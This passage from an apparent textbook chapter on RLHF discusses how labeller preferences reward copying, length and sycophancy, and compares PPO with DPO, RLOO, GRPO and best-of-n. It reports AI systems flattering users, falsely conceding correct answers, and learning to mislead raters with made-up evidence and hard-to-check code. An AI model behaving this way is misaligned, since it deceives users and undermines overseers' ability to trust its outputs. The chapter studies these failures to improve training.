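Even when the reward model correctly predicts which responses labellers prefer, their choices can differ from what users or developers want. This problem is distinct from over-optimisation, which exploits errors in the reward model's predictions. If labellers prefer confident cleaning advice that would scorch a tablecloth to cautious advice that would save it, a reward model that predicts their preferences perfectly will score the confident advice higher, and PPO will train the policy to write it. Collecting new comparisons from the same labellers won't help, because they will make the same choice again.

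Win rates can hide this problem because the same kind of people usually supply both the training comparisons and the final ratings. Ziegler and colleagues warned that a good result in such a test shows that the policy has learned to satisfy the labellers, but not that the labellers' judgements capture what matters.

### A summariser that copied

An early example was a summariser trained on human ratings. It copied whole sentences from its source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. But they preferred the first three sentences of the source to the model's summary 55% of the time on posts and 60% of the time on articles.

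A second policy, which had SFT on human-written summaries before PPO, copied far less. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each policy for accuracy:

| | Reddit, PPO only | Reddit, SFT then PPO | News, PPO only | News, SFT then PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences copied | 71% | 6% | 98% | 30% |
| Accurate summaries out of 30 | 26 | 11 | 29 | 20 |
| Preferred in a direct comparison | 80% | 20% | 74% | 26% |

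Copying was partly a legitimate way to earn high ratings, because a sentence copied from an article usually stays true, while the policy that paraphrased often swapped names or merged sentences incorrectly. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying. This doesn't explain why labellers also preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that copying is very easy to check for, so labellers who mainly looked for it could work quickly, but they did not test this explanation. They also missed the problem during the run because collecting comparisons while PPO was under way made quality control difficult.

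An obvious response is to instruct labellers better. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and sent them regular feedback. Their labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

Ziegler's labellers had preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human-written summary 97% of the time, but Stiennon's labellers rated simple copying poorly. This is good evidence that training labellers changes what they reward, although Stiennon and colleagues had also filtered the posts and summaries for quality. On news articles, their labellers still preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary. The researchers checked by hand and generally agreed, so what looked like bad judgement on news was partly a weakness in the human-written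 summaries.

### Longer answers

A preference for longer summaries is harder to classify as a mistake, because a longer summary can cover more of the post. Stiennon and colleagues found that correcting for length lowered their models' win rate against human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points, but labellers still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time.

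In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that length played a much larger role. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preferences, only one of which came from people hired to compare answers. To separate length from other improvements, they grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and measured how much the reward rose within each group. They also ran PPO with a reward that depended only on how close the answer's length was to a target. Language models imitating human raters then compared each policy's answers with the SFT model's.

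| | Web questions, human comparisons | Technical questions, user upvotes | Dialogue, synthetic preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against SFT, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against SFT, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Training pairs in which the longer answer won | 56% | 60% | 63% |

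The length-only policies did about as well as the ordinary ones, so a win rate can rise even when the reward doesn't measure quality. But they did more than add words. On web questions, the length-only policy won 56% of comparisons with answers averaging 118 tokens, whereas choosing the longest of eight SFT answers won 48% with an average of 141 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty prevented repetitive padding, so the policy had to add sensible detail instead. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53%. The simulated raters may themselves favour long answers, which limits what these win rates can show.

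The last row of the table suggests that raters are only partly to blame. They chose the longer answer to web questions just 56% of the time, yet the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72. The reward model amplified this mild preference, probably because length was the easiest pattern to learn.

Singhal and colleagues tried to remove the pattern by balancing the training pairs so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. This worked well on technical questions, where answers shrank to 148 tokens and the simulated raters preferred them to ordinary PPO's 57% of the time. But on web questions, the reward model's accuracy fell to 53%, barely better than guessing. On dialogue, the reward model kept most of its bias towards length, and the resulting policy lost to ordinary PPO.

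### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user instead of telling the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user questioned a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

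All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so the researchers looked for the cause in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. A logistic regression estimated how much each feature affected the labeller's choice. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points, and labellers also favoured truthful answers.

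But users are often right, and an assistant should then agree with them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separated valid claims from invalid ones. They used a language model to judge 41,783 examples from three datasets, including the Anthropic data. For each dataset, the table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one:

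| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Anthropic's crowdworkers leaned towards agreement mostly where it was appropriate. Community Alignment's raters, who came from five countries, showed almost no preference for agreement overall. But users of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts, strongly favoured answers that endorsed invalid moral claims. These results show that some datasets reward flattery where it could do harm, but they don't support the idea that raters generally want it.

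Even a slight lean can have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition from the formula for the optimal policy. For a prompt with a false claim, divide the reference model's answers into those that agree with the claim and those that correct it. The optimal policy's odds of agreeing are then

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{agree})}{\pi^*(\text{correct})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{agree})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct})} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{agree}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{correct}\big]}$$

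where both averages are over the reference model's answers. Training increases sycophancy on this prompt if the last fraction is above 1.

Suppose the reference model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.1 higher than every correction, which means labellers prefer agreement only 52.5% of the time. The optimal policy agrees 40% of the time at β = 0.1, and 97% of the time at InstructGPT's β of 0.02. A reference model that almost never agrees is much safer. If it agreed once in 1,000 attempts, the policy at β = 0.1 would agree about three times in 1,000.

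Training can favour answers that correct a user's mistake even when labellers prefer agreement in most comparisons. For example, an agreeing answer might beat each of nine ordinary corrections 60% of the time but lose to a tenth, excellent correction 99% of the time. Labellers would then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons. On the Bradley–Terry scale, however, the corrections would score slightly higher than the agreeing answer on average, and the excellent one far higher, so training would favour correction. A strong preference for very good corrections can therefore outweigh a mild general preference for agreement.

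Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first one, and had a model write 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling became more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its SFT counterpart. The agreeing answers were written under explicit instructions to agree, so the percentages may not match those for answers a policy produces during training.

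They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false claim. The smallest sufficient penalty is β times the logarithm of the last fraction in the formula, or 0.1 points in the example above. They prove that among all policies no more sycophantic than the reference model, the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one that ordinary RLHF aims for. But the method needs a detector for false claims and for agreement with them, and a policy could learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as by mentioning only favourable facts. They have not yet trained a model this way.

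They also conjecture that people favor sycophantic answers more when rating responses to their own prompts, because they are more likely to share any misconceptions in those prompts. The Chatbot Arena result is consistent with this, though that dataset differs from the others in many ways.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI collects ratings of this kind through ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. On 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

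In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy to giving too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The post describes the training as reinforcement learning with several reward signals but does not name the algorithm.

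The tests before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update because the users had liked it, a decision it later called wrong.

The episode is the clearest public case of ratings rewarding the wrong thing, because users' approval was part of both the training signal and the test meant to catch problems. The evidence about the exact cause is weaker, since OpenAI wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift and published no experiment that removed one change at a time.

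### Convincing raters without being right

Sycophancy wins approval by telling people what they already believe. A policy might also learn to make wrong answers more convincing to people who have no view. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with PPO on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the second, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs to solve competition problems.

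For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they imitated how people check code. Raters in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The reward's correlation with human ratings was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two raters, while true correctness had a correlation of only 0.49. The reward was therefore a good model of the raters, and its errors were largely the same as theirs.

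The team then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The raters did not know which model had written what. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the ratings a good deal:

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
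|---|---|---|---|
| Change in raters' approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, raters did worse than chance. The trained reading model's answers contained more plausible made-up evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The trained programming model produced tangled code with fewer helper functions, which led raters to rely on tests that the faulty programs often passed. Raters spent slightly longer on these programs than on the original model's, so they were not putting in less effort. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled raters far less.

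The reading results have a serious flaw, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models were never given the passage. The policy received only a short piece of it, which was too little to determine the right answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. Because neither model had enough information to identify the right answer in these cases, training could reward only persuasive arguments.

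They reran the setting with the general reward model, using the newer Llama 3.1 and giving both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

The original team defended the missing passages as deliberate, because human judges in an earlier study had not seen the full text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids, and that the paper never mentions the restriction. Their rerun covered one of the three settings and involved no human raters. About a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were also cut off, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. But that damage is much smaller, so the programming result is more credible.

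Both sides accept that training on human approval gives a policy some incentive to mislead, but they disagree about how strong that incentive is in ordinary training. In the corrected reading task, the policy could earn more reward by answering correctly, and it did. The risk is greatest on tasks where the rater can't check the answer, which include much of the work people now give to AI systems.

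### Whose preferences count

Often there is no single right answer, and the result depends on who the raters are. InstructGPT's 40 or so labellers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this group did not represent everyone who would use the model or be affected by it. They added that OpenAI's researchers, who wrote the labellers' instructions, and its customers, who supplied most of the prompts, also influenced the result.

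Screening and training can make labellers more consistent, but they can't remove real disagreement. When two of Ziegler's co-authors each chose the best of four Reddit summaries, they picked the same one 61% of the time, even though both understood the task and were trying to do it well. One summary might leave out an important fact while another gets a minor one wrong, and people weigh those faults differently. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labellers to describe a problem or propose a correction instead of choosing the best summary. Labellers may agree on what the faults are even when they disagree about which is worst.

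Different groups of raters can respond to the same change in opposite ways. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared claims with low and high stakes for the user. As the stakes rose, the preference for agreeing with the user grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points among Chatbot Arena's users but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 points among Anthropic's crowdworkers. In the Community Alignment dataset, it stayed close to zero. A developer's choice among these datasets therefore affects how the model will treat a user who is wrong about something important.

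Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative raters, then checking and reweighting the data so that it doesn't reward agreement where correction is needed. The low numbers from Community Alignment are encouraging, but that dataset also used different instructions and prompts, so its raters may not be the reason. The researchers also did not train a model on the rebalanced data. A broader pool of raters doesn't solve the earlier problem with averaging, since a single reward model still turns a 60–40 split into one score.

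### Experts, AI assistance and written principles

Raters with more expertise might help. In one case, OpenAI's testers noticed a problem with GPT-4o that ordinary users' ratings did not reveal. But Wen's raters made many mistakes even though they had relevant experience and earned bonuses for correct judgements. Time seems to have mattered as well as skill. The correct answers in the reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, and training on those answers improved accuracy. Slow, careful rating can give a better signal, but it costs far more per comparison.

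AI assistance could make careful checking less work. A second model might point out errors in an answer, write tests for a program or break a task into parts that a person can verify. In debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that more persuasive debaters led judges to more truthful answers, the opposite of what happened with Wen's raters, who heard only one side. Wen and colleagues caution that few studies have tested such assistance on subtle, misleading errors, where raters most need help.

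Developers can also replace some human ratings with a language model that judges answers against written principles. Shapira and colleagues think their results support this, since such a judge need not inherit the raters' wish to be agreed with. But principles can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 attractive-sounding values, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour agreement. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher with the rubrics that emphasised the values. This effect is small and comes from one model and deliberately chosen values. With randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions.

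A written principle also has no effect unless training or testing applies it. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI did not require the model to pass a test for it before release. After rolling back the update, OpenAI began adding such tests and committed to blocking launches over such problems even when users' ratings look good.

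## Whether PPO is needed: simpler methods compared

PPO needs four models, a steady supply of newly written answers and careful tuning. Several rival methods leave out some of these parts:

| Method | New answers during training | Reward model | Value model | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLOO and GRPO | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Online DPO | Yes | Yes, or another judge | No | Yes |
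| DPO | No | No | No | Yes |
| Best-of-n | No training | Yes, whenever a user asks something | No | No |

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n leaves the SFT model unchanged and uses more computation on each request. It has almost no settings to tune and benefits greatly from a good reward model. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) sampled 16 answers per prompt from a 13-billion-parameter SFT model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. This raised the average score on tests that require written answers by 5.8 points with a 13-billion-parameter reward model and by 10.3 points with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same data.

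PPO gained much less than best-of-n from the larger reward model. Its average on a wider set of tests rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because of better results on school mathematics. PPO may have gained less because best-of-n applies the reward model directly to the test answers, whereas PPO's gains on training prompts have to generalize to the test.

The drawback of best-of-16 is that it writes 15 extra answers for every request. After about 17,000 requests, it has written as many extra answers as InstructGPT's policy wrote in its whole PPO run. A product with millions of users would pass that point very quickly. Training is done once and gives part of the same improvement without the extra answers.

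### How DPO turns the policy into a reward model

Direct preference optimisation trains the policy on the labellers' comparisons directly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known optimum of the KL-penalised objective, which multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β) and divides by a constant Z. For a single prompt, taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

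$$r(y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi^*(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \log Z\big)$$

Every policy is therefore optimal for some reward, which we can read off from how far the policy has moved from the reference model. Nobody can compute Z, because it sums over all possible answers. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and β log Z is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting the difference into the usual loss for a reward model, with the policy in training in place of π*, gives the DPO loss:

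$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)\big] \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward that the policy implies, leaving out the constant.

The algebra holds for the wax answers. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives the full method 5.87 times as often as the reference model does, and the bare answer 0.29 times as often. The logarithms of these ratios are 1.77 and −1.23, which differ by 3, the gap between the two rewards.

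The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big)\big(\nabla \log \pi(y_w) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Training on each comparison raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Each update is weighted by the probability that the policy's implied rewards give to the wrong choice, so training concentrates on pairs that the policy still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight, the model could degenerate into nonsense.

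This method is much simpler than PPO because the policy doesn't have to generate answers during training and there is no value model to train. Lambert adds that developers can compute the reference model's probabilities for the whole dataset in advance, which halves peak memory because only the policy has to be loaded during training.

Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO matched or beat PPO. When a 6-billion-parameter model summarized Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time with DPO and 57% with PPO. People who compared the two methods' summaries chose DPO's 58% of the time. In a test with movie reviews, where a classifier supplied the true reward, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO was trained on that true reward.

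The dialogue test in "Direct Preference Optimization" was weaker. The researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to do better than a pretrained model with 2.8 billion parameters, so they used best-of-128 as a stand-in for PPO.

### The argument that DPO makes PPO redundant

The derivation suggests a strong conclusion, which needs three premises:

1. People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula for some reward.
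2. The comparisons cover the answers that matter, so they determine that reward wherever the policy might put its probability.
3. Training reaches the minimum of the DPO loss.

If all three conditions hold, DPO produces the optimal policy for the true reward. PPO could at best reach the same policy, and it would take more work and could fail in more ways.

DPO and PPO's reward model normally both rely on the Bradley–Terry assumption, so it doesn't favour either method. But when the data contain only one verdict on each pair, DPO's loss keeps falling as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of β. How far the policy moves then depends partly on when training stops, not only on β. Fitting a reward model to one verdict per pair would also push the two answers' scores ever further apart, but PPO balances the model's finite scores against an explicit penalty. Lambert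 lists variants of DPO that address this problem. Conservative DPO assumes that a certain share of the labels are wrong, and identity preference optimisation (IPO) changes the objective so that widening the gap indefinitely no longer lowers the loss.

Coverage is the weakest premise. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an example with three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two answers half the time each and never gives the third. The data contain one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. If the policy gives these two answers with probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is

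$$\log\big(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\big)$$

The loss is zero whenever b is zero. A policy that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore minimises the loss, even though nobody has judged the third answer. The KL-penalised objective rules this policy out because the reference model gives the third answer zero probability.

Real language models hardly ever give an answer a probability of exactly zero, so the example exaggerates the difference. A reward model can also overrate an answer that nobody compared, and PPO can then exploit that error. Xu and colleagues prove that any policy PPO can reach by fully optimising a fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach some of the policies that minimise the DPO loss. So DPO can still over-optimise without a reward model, and it lacks the check that PPO gets from generating an answer, scoring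 it and penalising its distance from the reference model.

In a small test with eight prompts and eight possible answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer that was not in the training data from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's reward model also gave such answers scores that were too high, but the KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

DPO looks strongest on the premise that training reaches the minimum. Its loss is an ordinary supervised one, while PPO often stops well short of its optimum, which probably explains the result with movie reviews. But with limited data, many policies share the same minimum, so reaching it does little to determine how a policy treats answers that aren't in the data.

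### Probability that moves to unseen answers

The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose the reference model assigns the preferred and rejected answers a probability of 2% each, and after training the policy assigns them 1% and 0.01%. At β = 0.1, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.49, but the policy produces the preferred answer half as often, and about three percentage points of probability have moved to other answers.

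Lambert says this pattern is common in DPO training and calls it preference displacement. He thinks it could be one reason methods that train on fresh answers do better, but says its practical effect is not well understood. Variants such as Cal-DPO and AlphaPO are meant to reduce it.

When PPO makes an answer less likely, it also makes other answers more likely, but the policy soon samples those answers and the reward model scores them. If the policy starts adding nine safety warnings to its advice about candle wax, the reward model may score those answers low and so discourage them. A fixed set of comparisons that contains no such answers provides no training signal against them.

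Sampling also lets PPO learn from prompts that nobody has labelled. Ivison and colleagues ran PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model on training prompts from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Accuracy on the test problems rose from 46% to 62%. Standard DPO would have needed new comparisons for those prompts.

### Online DPO

The usual reply is that DPO doesn't have to use old data. In online DPO, the current policy generates pairs of answers, a reward model or another judge picks the better one, and the policy trains on these preferences. Iterative DPO does the same in large batches.

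Xu and colleagues tested the idea on a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness, using Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The base for most of these runs was an SFT model further trained on safe answers from the dataset. Separate evaluation models measured safety and helpfulness, and a helpfulness of zero means the same as a published comparison model:

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
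|---|---|---|
| DPO without the extra SFT | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| DPO, without pairs in which both answers were unsafe | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Iterative DPO, one round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Fresh answers fixed DPO's safety problem but not its helpfulness problem. The results also depend heavily on the data. In the third row, removing unhelpful pairs improved helpfulness more than any number of new rounds did.

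Online DPO loses much of DPO's appeal because it has to generate answers during training, which is the slowest part of PPO, and needs a judge that remains reliable as the policy changes. Unlike PPO, it still doesn't need a value model.

The answers may not have to come from the policy itself. According to Lambert, work around the release of Tülu 3, an open model from late 2024, suggested that at least some of them should. But two open models released in 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, were trained on preferred answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and rejected answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. Their developers reasoned that a clear difference in quality within each pair matters more than which model wrote the answers.

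### RLOO and GRPO

Two other methods still use reinforcement learning and drop only the value model. Both sample several answers to each prompt and use their scores to estimate the typical score for that prompt.

REINFORCE is the basic policy gradient method, which treats the whole answer as one action. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples k answers and compares each reward with the average of the others:

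$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Leaving out the answer's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that answer, so the gradient stays unbiased. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Suppose four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6. Their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is 1.87.

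| Score | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.67 | −1.07 |
| 2 | −1.33 | −0.53 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 1.60 |

GRPO and RLOO both give every token of an answer the same advantage. If GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, its advantages would be −2, −1, 0 and 3, three quarters of RLOO's. Lambert points out that without this division the two methods' advantages always differ only by a constant factor, so the division is the real difference between them.

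Dividing by the standard deviation changes which prompts count most. If one answer in 16 is correct and the rewards are 1 and 0, the correct answer gets an advantage of 3.87. If eight are correct, each of them gets 1. Without the division, these advantages would be 0.94 and 0.5. GRPO therefore gives the most extra weight to prompts where almost all the answers are right or almost all are wrong. That can help with very hard problems, where a rare success is valuable. The variant Dr. GRPO removes the division to avoid this bias.

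With a learned reward, the division can also amplify noise in the reward model. Four equally good answers whose scores differ only because of noise, such as 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06, get the same advantages as the four in the table.

GRPO keeps PPO's probability ratio and clipping. Its original form also averages the loss over the tokens of each answer, so training discourages each token of a long bad answer less than each token of a short one. With an advantage of −1, for example, each token has a weight of −0.01 in a 100-token answer but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Later variants instead average over all the tokens in the batch or divide by a fixed maximum length.

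*DeepSeekMath* cites memory and accuracy as reasons for dropping the value model. GRPO was first used with a learned reward model and 64 answers per question. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. These gains are over the SFT model, so they show that GRPO works but not that it works better than PPO.

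Several later methods change the ratio. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) uses one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of its tokens' ratios. If each of 500 tokens has become 2% more likely, this ratio is 1.02, whereas multiplying the token ratios would give about 20,000. Clipped importance sampling policy optimisation (CISPO) limits the ratio but keeps every token contributing to the gradient, whereas PPO drops a token from the gradient once its ratio has passed the limit in the favoured direction. Lambert notes that both methods came from organisations training very large models that use only part of their network for each token, where single-token ratios can be especially erratic.

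Zhang points out that an agent's attempt at a task can last minutes, so sampling a group of attempts for each prompt is slow, while a value model has to be updated continually as the policy changes. His method needs only one attempt per prompt and no value model. It uses the same rearranged formula as DPO, but with numerical rewards in place of comparisons, and adjusts the policy until β times the log-ratio for each answer matches the reward minus a constant.

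### The case for taking PPO apart

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that RLHF doesn't have the problem PPO solves. PPO was designed for policies that start from random weights, where one bad update can destroy everything learned so far. RLHF starts from an SFT model, which already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so updates should be much less erratic.

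"Back to Basics" (Ahmadian et al., 2024) removed PPO's parts one at a time while training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's dialogue data. Raising the setting λ makes the advantages rely less on the value model's predictions at later tokens. The reward rose steadily with λ and was highest at λ = 1. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and turning it off did no harm. Removing the probability ratio as well left an ordinary token-level policy gradient, which did slightly better than PPO.

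They then compared complete methods by having GPT-4 judge each model's answers against the reference answers in the data. RAFT, also in the table, fine-tunes the policy on the best of its own samples.

| Method | Reddit summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama | Average tokens, last column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% | 61 |
| RLOO, 2 answers per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% | 59 |
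| RAFT, 4 answers per prompt | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% | 62 |
| REINFORCE with a running average as baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% | 47 |
| Token-level policy gradient with a value model | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% | 39 |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% | 17 |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% | 104 |

RLOO beat PPO in every setting. But the PPO model that scored 32% wrote answers averaging only 17 tokens, barely a sentence. That looks more like a failed run than a fair test of PPO, particularly since GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers. RLOO also used two or four samples per prompt, so each update included more answers. On Pythia dialogue, two samples beat four by 3.9 points, a reversal that suggests differences of a few points mean little here.

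The result on summaries is more convincing, since PPO was closer to the other methods and still lost. It supports the view that a value model adds little when answers are short and a reward model scores them at the end. But on long mathematical answers, ByteDance's researchers got their best results with λ below 1 and a carefully pretrained value model, and Wei and colleagues found that PPO did best when each update used few answers. Clipping also matters more when systems train on answers from earlier versions of the model, as many now do.

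### PPO against DPO on the same data

Ahmadian and colleagues found that DPO did better than PPO on dialogue. Xu and colleagues used the same Anthropic data with Llama 2 and found the opposite. In their comparison, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and the rest were ties. PPO won 36% of comparisons against iterative DPO and lost 28%.

The gap was much larger on competitive programming, where the reward came from running the program on test cases. Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama with 34 billion parameters and measured the share of problems solved within five attempts on a benchmark called APPS:

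| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

On CodeContests, a harder set, PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems with ten submissions per problem, compared with 15.2% for the SFT model and 3.2% for iterative DPO. Plain DPO solved none, because the model had started writing meaningless fragments of code.

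DPO's score of zero suggests that the run was broken rather than that DPO is slightly worse. DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, which may have been quite unlike the model's own. For iterative DPO on APPS, the model often wrote no correct program, so the researchers used one from the dataset. The coverage premise fails under these conditions. The experiments also used checkable rewards, so they are weaker evidence about training on people's preferences. PPO's advantage also depended on model size, and with 7 billion parameters it did no better than SFT.

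Ivison and colleagues ran the most careful comparison with learned rewards. They trained copies of the same 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with DPO and with PPO on the same five sets of labelled preference pairs, then tested them on 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | DPO average | PPO average |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange votes | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 57.8 | 57.9 |
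| Nectar, labelled by a model | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback, labelled by a model | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. Its coding score was higher with every dataset, by 2.9 points on average. Its 2.3-point lead on safety came almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where DPO's score fell to 67.3 and PPO's only to 79.4. PPO was 2.5 points behind on truthfulness. Models trained with PPO were much more likely to reason step by step on math problems, which may explain part of their lead in math.

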